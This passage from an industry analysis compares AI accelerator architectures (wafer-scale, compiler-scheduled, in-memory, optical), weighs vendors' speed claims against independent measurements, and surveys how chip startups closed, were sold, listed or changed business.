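Tenstorrent uses small general-purpose processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Its Blackhole chip has 140 compute units, up from 80 in the previous generation, and each unit contains five of these processors. Blackhole also has 16 larger cores that can run Linux, so the card can act as its own host.

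Cerebras went furthest, making one processor from a whole silicon wafer, which chipmakers normally cut into many chips. Its third-generation processor, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres and has about 900,000 cores. It holds 44 GB of SRAM with a combined bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, more than 6,000 times that of an H100's HBM. Spare cores replace those with manufacturing defects. The system draws 23 to 25 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and a single power or cooling fault can take the whole processor offline.

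The previous version of Cerebras's chip, with 40 GB of memory, was meant to hold even big models on the wafer, according to *AI Accelerators*. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had already published in 2020, needs 350 GB at 16 bits. Ali and colleagues write that a WSE-3 can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but that takes 70 GB and the chip has 44 GB, so the model needs two wafers, or four at 16 bits. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone was a plausible plan when Cerebras and Groq started, but that language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory. They work for Google, which makes a competing chip, but the memory figures above support their conclusion.

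### Groq's compiler-scheduled chip

The Lincoln survey counts Groq's chip as a tensor array. Its most unusual feature is that the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, decides before the program starts exactly when each unit will act and when each number will move. *ADSEQ* (2025) describes a chip with no control flow, meaning it never chooses between instructions as it runs. Strips of memory alternate with strips of arithmetic units, and data streams across them. The chip has no caches or circuits for settling conflicts, so a given program always takes the same number of cycles.

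Groq's design has predictable response times and uses almost all of the hardware even with one user, but Groq gave up flexibility and memory capacity to achieve this. A program whose path depends on its data is hard to schedule in advance, and *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* lists fast-changing model designs and very large models as weak points.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and now uses it only for decode. The Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM, and a rack of 256 holds 128 GB. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the Groq chips. Amazon splits the work in the same way between its Trainium chips and Cerebras machines. Intel has a similar arrangement with SambaNova, whose chips combine SRAM with HBM and up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. Ali and colleagues see the use of Cerebras machines for decode as a concession that SRAM is not the economical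 place to do prefill. Designs that were meant to replace GPUs are now used, in part, as specialised complements to chips with HBM.

### Computing in memory and with light

A chip full of SRAM still has to move each weight a short distance to a multiplier. In-memory designs save energy by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored, so only the inputs and results have to move. The Corsair card from d-Matrix does this with digital circuits. It has 2,048 blocks, each a 64×64 array of SRAM cells with arithmetic built in, and the company aims it at data-centre services that need quick answers for small batches. The arithmetic circuits take up area that could have held more memory, so capacity is again the weak point.

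Ma and Patterson give other reasons for caution, based on their experience with a related approach, putting processors into DRAM chips. This approach offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the software has to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. They found this too hard for large language models in data centres. They think the approach may still suit phones, which run smaller models for one user.

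Mythic used analogue circuits. Its chips store each weight in a flash memory cell by setting how easily current passes through the cell. The chip applies the input as a voltage, the resulting current is proportional to the input times the weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so multiplication and addition need no logic circuits. However, electrical noise limits the precision, the chip has to convert signals between digital and analogue form, and rewriting the cells is slow. *Compiling Neural Networks for a Computational Memory Accelerator* (2020) explains that because reconfiguring such arrays is so inefficient, the compiler has to lay the network out across them in advance.

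This is acceptable in a camera that runs one network for years, but not in a data centre that keeps switching models. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) reports that one Mythic chip processed 900 images a second on the image network ResNet-50, compared with 4,292 for Nvidia's T4 card. The T4 draws far more power, so comparing speed alone makes Mythic's chip look worse than it is.

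Lightmatter set out to multiply with light. In an optical processor, beams carrying the inputs pass through a mesh of tiny optical elements whose settings represent the weights, and combine to give the sums. The multiplication itself takes very little time or energy. But the memory is still electronic, so the chip has to convert signals to light on the way in and back to electrical form on the way out.

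As of summer 2025, Lightmatter and two other optical companies had still not released a commercial accelerator, according to Reuther and colleagues. A fourth, Q.ANT, had released one and hoped to match conventional chips within a few years. Faster multiplication would do little to speed up text generation, because a GPU generating text for one user already leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

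### Chips fixed to one kind of model

Etched originally planned to build the transformer's sequence of operations into the chip's circuits, which puts the design near the specialised end of the Lincoln scale. The chip could run different transformers by loading their weights, but no other kind of network. Leaving out the circuits that other networks need makes room for more multipliers. By the roofline rule, more multipliers speed up prefill and large batches, but not generation for a single user, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

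Reuther and colleagues report that they rarely see fully fixed-function AI chips, because most customers need to run several models on the same hardware. Etched has since broadened its goals.

### From image networks to language models

Many of these companies chose their designs when ResNet-50 was a standard test. An image network slides the same small sets of weights across a picture, so it uses each weight many times. Of Google's two image networks, the one with more reuse used each weight about 360 times per image on average. A dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token) uses each weight once per token during decode. ResNet-50 also has only about 25 million weights, which fit easily into the SRAM of a Groq or Graphcore chip. For a few years it was reasonable to think external memory was unnecessary.

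Untether AI, a startup that shut down in 2025, built its chips on that idea. Its first accelerator card had four chips with 250,000 processing elements inside ordinary SRAM arrays. The chips had no connection to external memory and handled only 8-bit integers. XPU.pub's *Untethered*, a post by an industry analyst, reports that the second-generation chip was much more energy-efficient than an Nvidia GPU on the MLPerf benchmark. However, Untether published results only for ResNet-50.

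The second chip could also use 64 GB of external memory, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 GB at 8 bits. At 4 bits the weights would fit, but the memory is LPDDR5, a type common in phones. Ma and Patterson list a typical 16 GB module at 51 GB/s, so four would supply about 200 GB/s, enough for about six tokens a second. Several chips together could, in theory, have held a larger model and run it faster. XPU.pub concludes that Untether was practically confined to image networks and that this niche was too small to sustain it. The memory design may not have been the only cause, since Nvidia's dominance was also a factor, but it kept the company out of the fastest-growing part of the market.

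The work that Google's AI chips had to do changed quickly. According to *TPU v4* (2023), transformers made up more than 20% of the work on Google's third-generation TPUs two years after the first transformer paper, and large language models made up more than 30% of the work on the fourth generation two years after GPT-3. The paper warns that the mix can shift sharply while a new machine is still in development, and Google had to expect this even though it knew its own researchers' plans.

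The same change helped Groq. On ResNet-50 its chip processed 21,700 images a second, well ahead of Nvidia's V100 but behind the A100 at 38,010. Once customers wanted text quickly, the chip's fast SRAM mattered far more, and an old 14-nanometre design could generate text for a single user faster than much newer GPUs. Groq's designers chose the architecture well before anyone was selling chatbots, so at least part of this success was luck.

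### The hardware lottery

Workloads influence how chips are designed, and the available chips in turn influence which workloads researchers develop. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had backpropagation, the key training method, by the 1960s and rediscovered it twice. They had deep image networks by the end of the 1980s. The field did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades after most of the pieces were in place. CPUs were bad at multiplying large matrices, and the specialised machines of the 1980s mostly suited the logic-based AI of the time. Then researchers tried GPUs, which were made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train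 a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did it with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker argues that specialised accelerators make a research idea's success depend even more on whether it suits the available hardware. She cites a 2019 paper by two Google researchers on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. The design's unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which their makers had tuned for ordinary matrix multiplication, so researchers who wanted to try it at scale faced an obstacle unrelated to its merits.

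Nobody knows how well capsule networks would have done on suitable hardware. They may have been a weaker idea, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for upcoming chips, which creates a market for them. In an example from Hooker's own essay, chipmakers had begun to sell chips that can skip zeros in a network after researchers showed that the method was useful. So hardware's bias against an idea can fade, but only if the idea has enough commercial promise to justify a new chip.

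*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and warns that hardware built for transformers may hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it several times. But Ma and Patterson find that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which is relatively easy to supply. If they are right, today's GPUs suit diffusion fairly well, and other obstacles explain why transformers still dominate.

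The transformer's history fits Hooker's argument better. Earlier networks for text read one word at a time, while a transformer processes its whole input in parallel, which lets GPUs and TPUs train it on far more data. When it generates text, however, it uses the same chips very inefficiently. Researchers apparently chose it because it trained well, and startups selling inference chips have to deal with that inefficiency. A startup whose chip favours another kind of network depends on somebody training a good one, most likely on GPUs.

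### Vendors' claims and outside measurements

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main shared test for AI hardware. It fixes the model, the required accuracy and the limits on response time, and companies submit their own results. Few chip startups have used it much. In 2021 Reuther and colleagues collected speeds on image networks for 16 processors from companies other than Google. Four of the results, three for Nvidia products and one for a Qualcomm product, came from MLPerf. The figures for Groq, Mythic, Tenstorrent and Habana came from other sources. Graphcore had submitted training results to MLPerf by then, and Untether later submitted ResNet-50 scores.

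The 2021 comparison also shows that peak speed is a poor guide for buyers. Groq's chip had a higher stated peak than Nvidia's A100 but processed 43% fewer images. The survey estimated that Groq's chip used 11% of its peak, the A100 24% and Habana's Goya 62%. These percentages are rough, and some may be half of what they should be, because the survey counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation while makers generally count it as two when they state a peak.

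MLPerf measures a machine's total output, which does not show the advantage of a chip that serves each user very quickly. Makers of SRAM-based chips therefore have a fair reason not to submit results, but their absence leaves buyers with less to check. The benchmark has since added tests with tighter response-time limits. In the 2026 round, AMD's MI355X led on Llama 2 70B.

Independent figures for speed per user come mostly from Artificial Analysis, a company that times commercial model services. Ali and colleagues gathered these figures and the vendors' own in October 2026.

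| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second per user | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion class | GPU cloud services | About 30–200 | Independent |
| Llama 3 70B | Groq, first generation | 284 | Independent, published by Groq |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SambaNova SN40L | 461 | Vendor |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras CS-3 | 2,100 | Vendor |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras CS-3 | 1,800 | Vendor |
| Llama 4 Scout | Cerebras CS-3 | Over 2,600 | Independent |
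| Kimi K2.6 (about 1 trillion parameters) | Cerebras CS-3 | About 1,000 | Independent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | Over 4,400 | Vendor |

Outside measurements confirm that Cerebras and Groq have delivered faster text for a single user, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. Cerebras reported a lower speed for the 8-billion-parameter model than for one almost nine times as large, which suggests that it measured them with different software or settings. Llama 4 Scout and Kimi K2.6 are mixture-of-experts models, which read only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they run faster than their size implies.

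The GPU figures also depend heavily on the operator. A cloud service can lower its costs by putting more users in each batch, but each user then receives text more slowly. Ali and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia, therefore argue that a fair test has to hold cost or total useful output constant. None of the published figures come from such a test.

Etched made the boldest claim. In June 2024 it announced a chip called Sohu and said that a server with eight of them would replace 160 H100s, or 20 per chip. It promised that the server would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so each Sohu would have to perform almost 9 quadrillion operations a second, over four times the H100's 8-bit peak. At that rate, one Sohu could match 20 H100s only if the H100s were running far below their peak. The promised speed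 was also the total output from large batches, which gives little indication of how fast one user would get an answer.

No outsider has published a test of it. The 2025 Lincoln survey, which lists chips with public figures for speed and power, does not include Etched, and neither does the October 2026 collection by Ali and colleagues. Etched shipped its first rack only in the summer of 2026. By then Nvidia was selling the B200, which has more than twice the H100's 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth. Even if Etched had fully met its target of a 20-fold lead over the H100, its lead over the B200 would have been less than tenfold.

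Newer claims are no easier to check. No one has independently tested Nvidia's claim that racks of Groq 3 chips generate 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as GPUs with HBM, or Amazon's claim that its pairing with Cerebras gives about five times as much high-speed capacity in the same space.

Speed per user is also a poor guide to cost. At 2024 prices, a Cerebras CS-3 cost $2–3 million and a server with eight GPUs cost $300,000–600,000. From these prices, Ali and colleagues estimate that the CS-3 has to do roughly five to ten times as much work as the server, at the same response time, to match it on cost. Holding Kimi K2.6 entirely in SRAM would take at least 12 CS-3s, or more than $24 million of hardware, even at 4 bits per weight.

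## How accelerator companies fail, sell or go public

Several of the companies behind these designs have lost their independence, though few went bankrupt. More often, a larger company bought the startup, licensed its technology or hired its engineers. Some startups went public or moved into another business. Mythic and SambaNova nearly failed before finding new investors.

### Closures

Wave Computing, a Californian company founded in 2008, raised more than $200 million for a dataflow processor with about 16,000 small processing elements, aimed at training in data centres. In June 2018 it bought MIPS, an older firm that licensed processor designs to other chipmakers. Wave's own systems never sold in volume, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. The business came out of bankruptcy a year later under the name MIPS, dropped the accelerator and went back to licensing ordinary processor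 designs.

Untether AI of Toronto raised more than $150 million and shipped two generations of chips before closing in June 2025. Its chips had too little memory for language models. XPU.pub reports that the company stopped supplying and supporting both its hardware and its software, and that AMD hired the engineers. Customers who had built products around the chip could no longer get replacements or compiler updates. XPU.pub wrote that the best hope for the remaining small suppliers was a sale to one of the big cloud companies, and saw AMD's hiring of the staff without the business as a sign that even this exit had closed. At least one startup still found an exit six months later, when Nvidia agreed to pay many billions of dollars for Groq's technology and staff.

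Esperanto Technologies, founded in California in 2014, put more than a thousand small RISC-V cores on one low-power inference chip and raised more than $120 million. It began winding down in mid-2025, after larger companies had hired away most of its engineers at salaries it could not match. A startup called Ainekko then bought the chip designs and published them as open source.

### Intel's purchases of Nervana and Habana

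Intel bought Nervana in August 2016 and planned a first product for 2017. After repeated delays, it launched a commercial version of the chip in November 2019. A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli startup founded in 2016 that was already selling an inference chip and had early customers for its training chip, Gaudi. In early 2020, a few months after the Nervana launch, Intel stopped developing the Nervana chips.

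Habana's design lasted longer. Amazon rented out Gaudi machines from 2021, and Intel released two more generations. But Intel abandoned its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024, blaming the change from one generation to the next and software that was hard to use. It had planned to merge the Gaudi line with its GPUs in a chip called Falcon Shores, but decided in January 2025 not to sell that chip. According to *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026), the Intel accelerators in a system Intel demonstrated in November 2026 were GPUs.

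Both startups' investors did well, but the technology suffered because Intel kept changing which architecture it backed. An independent company with a single product doesn't face that risk in the same way.

### Graphcore and Hailo

Graphcore started in Bristol in 2016 and raised about $700 million to build chips with many small cores. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in December 2020. Microsoft was an investor and offered the chips on its cloud, but the large orders Graphcore needed did not follow. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. The company warned in its accounts that it might not be able to continue without new money. In late 2023 it withdrew from most of its business in China, citing American export rules.

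SoftBank, the Japanese group that controls the chip designer Arm, bought Graphcore in July 2024. It did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $600 million, about a fifth of Graphcore's 2020 valuation and less than its investors had put in. SoftBank kept the company's name and Bristol headquarters, and it has the money to fund another chip. In 2025 Graphcore announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years.

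Hailo had far more customers but ended in much the same way. It started in Tel Aviv in February 2017 and made chips for cameras, cars and industrial machines. It raised $344 million and reached a $1 billion valuation in October 2021, according to Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*. Its backers included several Israeli car importers. HP used its accelerators in shop checkout systems, and about 80% of its 10,000 developers worked with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists.

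Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) reports that Hailo struggled to earn significant revenue and laid off half its staff. Microchip, an American maker of controllers for industrial and military equipment, then agreed in July 2026 to buy it, and the deal closed on 21 September. The companies did not disclose the price, but Globes describes it as small and puts the investors' losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. Microchip said the purchase would not materially affect its results.

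Microchip counts more than 100 Hailo customers, while Globes reports dozens, mostly in East Asia and especially China. Either way, Hailo had many customers, so the problem was probably how little each one spent. Peddie sees few technical links between Hailo's products and Microchip's, and expects Microchip to keep selling Hailo's chips as a separate line. Microchip tends to keep products available for decades because its customers install a part in a factory or an aircraft and need the same one 20 years later.

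Chip makers have paid more for other edge companies. NXP, a Dutch supplier to the car industry, agreed in early 2025 to pay $307 million for Hailo's competitor Kinara. In the same quarter as the Hailo sale, the American chipmaker Analog Devices agreed to buy Alif Semiconductor for $1.35 billion, according to *Jon Peddie Research releases Q3 2026 AI processor industry report* (Peddie, 2026). Hailo may have been less valuable to a buyer because it mainly sold an accelerator that works alongside another company's processor, whereas Alif makes complete low-power controllers with built-in AI circuits.

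### Nvidia's licence-and-hire deal with Groq

Groq had raised almost $2 billion, according to Peddie's *AI processor start-ups*. A $750 million round in September 2025 valued it at $6.9 billion, up from $2.8 billion. On 24 December, Groq announced that Nvidia would license its inference technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. The licence is not exclusive, so in principle Groq could offer the same technology to others. Groq continues under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and still runs its cloud service, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

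Press reports put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report lists a lower figure, $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Future pay for the engineers who moved could explain the difference, since accounting rules generally exclude such pay from a purchase price, or the press figure may have been too high. Either way, Nvidia paid at least 2.4 times what investors had valued the whole company at three months earlier.

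Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset. Goodwill includes the value of a team that already works together, which suggests that Nvidia was paying partly for the team. Companies record goodwill only when they acquire a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as an acquisition, although the two companies had announced it as a licence.

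Competition law probably influenced the form of Nvidia's deal with Groq. Nvidia had already failed to buy Arm after regulators objected. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called antitrust the main risk and wrote that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive", according to IEEE ComSoc.

Nvidia presented a Groq-based product in March 2026. On 24 August it announced that the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of up to 256 chips, had entered full production, and named the cloud company Nebius as its first committed customer, according to Wheatley's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a 100,000-token prompt. Later that week Nvidia's finance chief said she expected volume shipments to early customers to begin only later in the quarter,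 according to Eastmoney's *英伟达首席财务官表示：预计将在本季度晚些时候开始向早期客户大规模出货Groq 3 LPX* (2026).

Eight months is much too short to design and manufacture such a chip from scratch, so Groq had presumably done most of the design work before the deal. Nvidia could add GPUs for prompt processing, links between the chips, and access to nearly every large buyer of AI hardware.

Nvidia's Groq deal raised hopes at other startups. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* that Sid Sheth, chief executive of d-Matrix, took the deal as proof that the market had accepted his approach. Matt Murphy of the venture firm Menlo Ventures was more cautious, and told Goldman it was hard to know which companies had something significant and which were just benefiting from a rising market.

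### Stock listings

Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, disclosing in its prospectus that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 was also buying a stake, which led to a long national-security review in the United States. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, just after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion. In January 2026 it announced an agreement to supply OpenAI with more than $10 billion of computing over several years. It had completed its listing by late June, according to 董's article *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The delay allowed Cerebras to go public with a second very large customer, although its sales still depend on a handful of buyers.

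Four Chinese companies, which the industry calls the "four little dragons", listed within about ten months. All four make accelerators for data centres.

| Company | Founded | Listing | Money raised | Revenue in 2024 (yuan) | Net loss in 2024 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Shanghai, December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | 440 million | 1.5 billion |
| MetaX | 2020 | Shanghai, December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | 740 million | 1.4 billion |
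| Biren | 2019 | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | 340 million | 1.5 billion |
| Enflame | 2018 | Shanghai, third quarter of 2026 | 6 billion yuan sought | 720 million | 1.5 billion |

Each company lost roughly two to five times its revenue in 2024. Graphcore's ratio was far worse, but a Western startup with losses like these would still have had trouble listing. Chinese investors were eager to buy, and Moore Threads' shares rose more than fivefold on their first day and MetaX's nearly eightfold. The buyers were betting that export controls and government policy would push Chinese customers towards domestic chips. The same controls had hurt Moore Threads and Biren, which lost access to TSMC when the United States put them on its trade blacklist in October 2023.

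A listing is therefore better evidence about stock market conditions and government policy than about the quality of a company's chips. It also provides money for the next generation of chips and requires the company to publish accounts, so outsiders can then check its sales.

More Chinese companies are preparing to go public. Denglin, which makes low-power accelerators for inference, cleared its hearing at the Hong Kong exchange in October 2026 and hopes to raise $300–400 million, according to *Denglin advances Hong Kong IPO plans* (Blackwood, 2026). It sold 10,344 processors in the first four months of the year for about $2,430 each on average and reported a small adjusted profit. It has less than 1% of the Chinese market, so a company can evidently reach the stock exchange while supplying very little computing power.

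### Changes of business

Some companies survive by dropping their accelerators and selling something else. Lightmatter, founded in Boston in 2017 to build chips that multiply with light, now mainly sells optical links that carry data between other companies' chips. The change made technical sense because data has to travel between chips anyway, while optical arithmetic adds extra signal conversions. It also made Lightmatter a possible supplier to the large chipmakers instead of a rival. The company raised $400 million in October 2024 at a valuation of $4.4 billion.

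Cornami, in California, designed a chip with many small cores that software can rearrange for each task, and at first promoted it for neural networks. It then turned to fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The method is so slow on ordinary processors that customers may well pay for special hardware. A SoftBank fund led a $68 million investment in Cornami in 2022. The company neither closed nor sold itself, but it is no more relevant to forecasts of AI hardware than one that did.

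### Mythic, SambaNova and Intel's withdrawn offer

Mythic had raised about $165 million for its analogue chips when it ran out of cash in November 2022, before earning meaningful revenue. A list of closures compiled at the end of that year would probably have included Mythic, but the company raised $13 million from new and existing investors in March 2023 and continued with a much smaller team. It raised another $125 million in December 2025.

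SambaNova's reversal was larger. The Californian company started in 2017 and raised $676 million in 2021 at a valuation of more than $5 billion. In April 2025 it cut about 15% of its staff and gave up on training to concentrate on inference. By the end of that year Intel had reportedly signed a preliminary agreement to buy it for about $1.6 billion. Lip-Bu Tan was both Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's chairman during the negotiations.

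Intel's talks to buy SambaNova collapsed in January 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *ok no wedding but can we still date*. On 21 January, Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026) reported that SambaNova was looking for $300–500 million from other investors. On 24 February, SambaNova (2026) announced a $350 million round, a new chip called the SN50, and SoftBank as the chip's first customer. Intel's venture arm took part in the round. Intel also agreed to promote joint systems to its own customers, according to CRN's *Intel Inks ‘Multiyear’ AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*. Intel ended up with about 9% of SambaNova, which investors then valued at roughly $2 billion, according to figures from The Information relayed by 董.

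In July the investment firm General Atlantic led a $1 billion funding round that valued SambaNova at $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*). In October the company announced that Oracle planned to deploy SambaNova machines for AI laboratories (SambaNova, 2026). In November SambaNova and Intel demonstrated their joint system at a conference.

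SambaNova's valuation rose to almost seven times Intel's offer in about six months. The increase has partly a commercial basis, since the company had a new chip and a cloud business planned by the private equity firm Vista came with $3.5 billion in revenue commitments. But Vista is also a SambaNova shareholder, and the claim that the new chip, the SN50, has more than three times the throughput of Nvidia's B200 comes from SambaNova itself. The Groq deal had also made investors keener on all inference startups. If Intel had completed the purchase in January, SambaNova would have sold for a third of its peak valuation and been remembered, like Graphcore, as a disappointment.

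### Five recurring causes and their exceptions

Founders and analysts give similar reasons when an accelerator company fails. Most of these reasons also apply to companies that survived.

Software is the most common complaint. Most AI developers use programs that Nvidia's CUDA software has supported for years, while a new chip needs its own compiler and libraries, and customers' engineers lose time to every fault in them. Intel named software as a reason for Gaudi's weak sales, although it had far more programmers than any startup. Groq and Cerebras had the same problem, and in 2024 both began to sell the output of their chips through cloud services. Their own engineers adapted a few popular open models to the hardware, and customers sent in text and paid by the token without learning anything about the chip. This works well for inference on standard models but would be much less useful to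 a laboratory that wants to train a new kind of network.

Dependence on one customer has proved less dangerous than it looks. Cambricon, the Chinese company that made its name with AI circuits for Huawei's phones, earned about 98% of its revenue from Huawei in 2017 and 2018. Huawei then replaced those circuits with its own design. Cambricon listed in Shanghai in 2020, sold to Chinese computing centres, and lost money for years until export controls brought it more customers. Cerebras depended almost as heavily on G42. Denglin, which is about to list, still gets 90.4% of its revenue from five customers and 38% from one, Blackwood reports. Hailo had many customers, but together they spent too little. A dominant customer at least pays for development while a company looks for others. Dependence is fatal mainly when that customer leaves before the company has found replacements or new funding.

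Delays badly hurt Nervana because Intel could compare Nervana's unfinished product with one that Habana was already delivering. But FuriosaAI's RNGD chip was about a year late, and the company is still independent, having turned down an offer of about $800 million from Meta in 2025. Etched shipped its first rack two years after announcing its chip, and its valuation kept rising. Investors will apparently forgive a delay if the market is growing and no rival has yet met the same need. However, Etched has sold hardware for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether it will survive.

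Nvidia's release schedule makes any delay more damaging to a startup. Graphcore announced its second-generation chip in July 2020, two months after Nvidia announced the A100, and its next version in March 2022, the same month as the H100. Nvidia has since moved from a new generation about every two years to a major release nearly every year, while a startup needs two to three years to reach tape-out. A startup that aims to beat Nvidia's current chip will therefore have to compete with a chip that is two or three releases newer. Groq avoided this problem for a while because Nvidia's new releases had done less to improve how fast a single user gets text.

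Accelerator companies also have to pay for their next chip, which industry sources say costs $500 million for the most ambitious designs. All the money Graphcore ever raised would pay for one such chip, with little left for a second attempt. The same sum would cover roughly a week of NVIDIA's operating expenses, which were $9.2 billion, or about $100 million a day, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter. A company can manage on a smaller budget if it uses an older manufacturing process, but it is then unlikely to compete for data-centre orders. Mythic's first chips used a 40-nanometre process, on which a new version costs far less than on the newest processes, and this probably helped it get through 2023 on $13 million.

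These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of surviving any one handicap. The data-centre survivors had continued financing through years of losses, and customers with a particular reason to want something other than an Nvidia GPU. Customers of Groq and Cerebras wanted speed for each user, while those of the Chinese companies were responding to export controls and national policy. Graphcore offered a different architecture for much the same work as Nvidia's GPUs, and most potential buyers could buy the GPUs instead.

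### What happens to the chips afterwards

A forecaster cannot tell from a startup's disappearance alone whether the world will have more or less computing as a result. When Wave and Untether closed, their accelerators went off the market. AMD may well use what Untether's engineers learned, but nobody outside the company will be able to trace it. Esperanto's design is now free to use, but anyone who wanted to make new chips from it would still have to pay for a tape-out and software.

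Purchases have had more varied results. Under Intel, Nervana's chips barely reached the market, and Gaudi sold in modest numbers for several years. Groq's technology is now part of the product line of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI hardware. If Groq-based racks made up only 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, they would have brought in about $1.1 billion, more than half of what Groq raised in nine years.

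When a chip startup is acquired, its team can matter more than the product it was working on. In 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip startup, for a reported $350 million. Annapurna was not designing AI accelerators then, so it would not have appeared on a list of AI chip startups. Its engineers later designed Trainium, an AI accelerator that Amazon now installs in very large numbers.

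Some exits hardly matter to a forecast of data-centre computing, whatever happens to the product. Microchip may sell Hailo's chips for decades without visibly changing the total. Hailo's first main chip performs 26 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 1/76 of the peak speed of one H100. A million of them would match the peak speed of about 13,000 H100s, but they could not work together on a large model.

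For a data-centre chip, the forecaster needs to know whether the new owner still sells it, how many the owner can have made, and whether customers buy it in addition to the owner's other chips or instead of them. A cloud company that spends part of a fixed budget on Groq racks will buy fewer GPUs, so counting every rack as extra capacity would overstate the gain. But HBM supply limits how many GPUs Nvidia can build, and Groq's chips do not use HBM, so at least some of the racks probably add capacity.

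## Why counts of AI chip companies disagree and what they say about turnover

To calculate how often accelerator companies disappear, a forecaster needs the number of exits and the number of companies that could have exited. The second number is harder to get. The Lincoln survey listed about 50 companies in the summer of 2025, and the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 137 at the end of September. Most of the gap comes from different rules about which companies to include.

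### What each list includes

The Lincoln group compiles its survey for engineers choosing hardware, mainly for government and industrial uses. It includes a product only if its peak speed and peak power are public. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) deliberately left out information from startups in their "silent period", though the group said it had ways to get it. That edition also left out most FPGAs, as well as smartphone accelerators, which would need a lot of re-engineering to work in another device. The group later stopped listing research chips because buyers cannot order them.

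The 2025 table has 127 products, 29 of them from Nvidia. Reuther and colleagues explain why they removed several earlier entries. Untether AI and Esperanto were closing, and AlphaICs, which made edge chips, no longer seemed to be in business. Cornami had switched to encryption. AImotive sells a circuit design for other companies to build into their chips, not a chip of its own. Intel had cancelled its Xe-HPC, but other Intel products stayed in the table.

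Only three of those six companies were removed because they went out of business. Two others, Achronix and Bitmain, are in the 2023 table but not the 2025 one, and their absences are not individually explained. Counting every missing name as a failure would greatly overstate the failure rate.

The publication rule also excludes companies with real products. SambaNova is not in the 2025 table, presumably because it has not published the figures. Horizon Robotics appears only with an old car chip, because the group was still waiting for speed and power figures for two newer ones already on the market.

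The news site The Information lists only startups. Its launch article described 18 challengers to Nvidia and named AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors outside the list. According to Palazzolo, in *AI Chip Database*, the 18 had raised more than $4 billion and had a combined value of $18 billion. A later version lists more than 25 startups that have raised over $10 billion and have a combined value of $38 billion. That value is out of date, because the latest valuations of Etched, SambaNova and Fractile alone add up to $39 billion. The list also includes startups that write software for AI chips, which the Lincoln group would leave out.

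Jon Peddie Research counts the widest range of companies. It includes startups and public companies that Peddie describes in *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q3’25 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report* as "actively manufacturing or planning to manufacture AI processors". It also includes companies that only license designs and cloud companies that make chips for their own data centres. It excludes memory suppliers, according to GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report*.

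The firm charges $2,500 for one quarterly report and $4,000 for a year's worth, and it advises companies choosing a supplier. A long list and the prospect of many failures make that advice easier to sell. But nobody else publishes a count so often, and most articles that give a number of AI chip companies seem to take it from this firm.

### How the firm's figures moved

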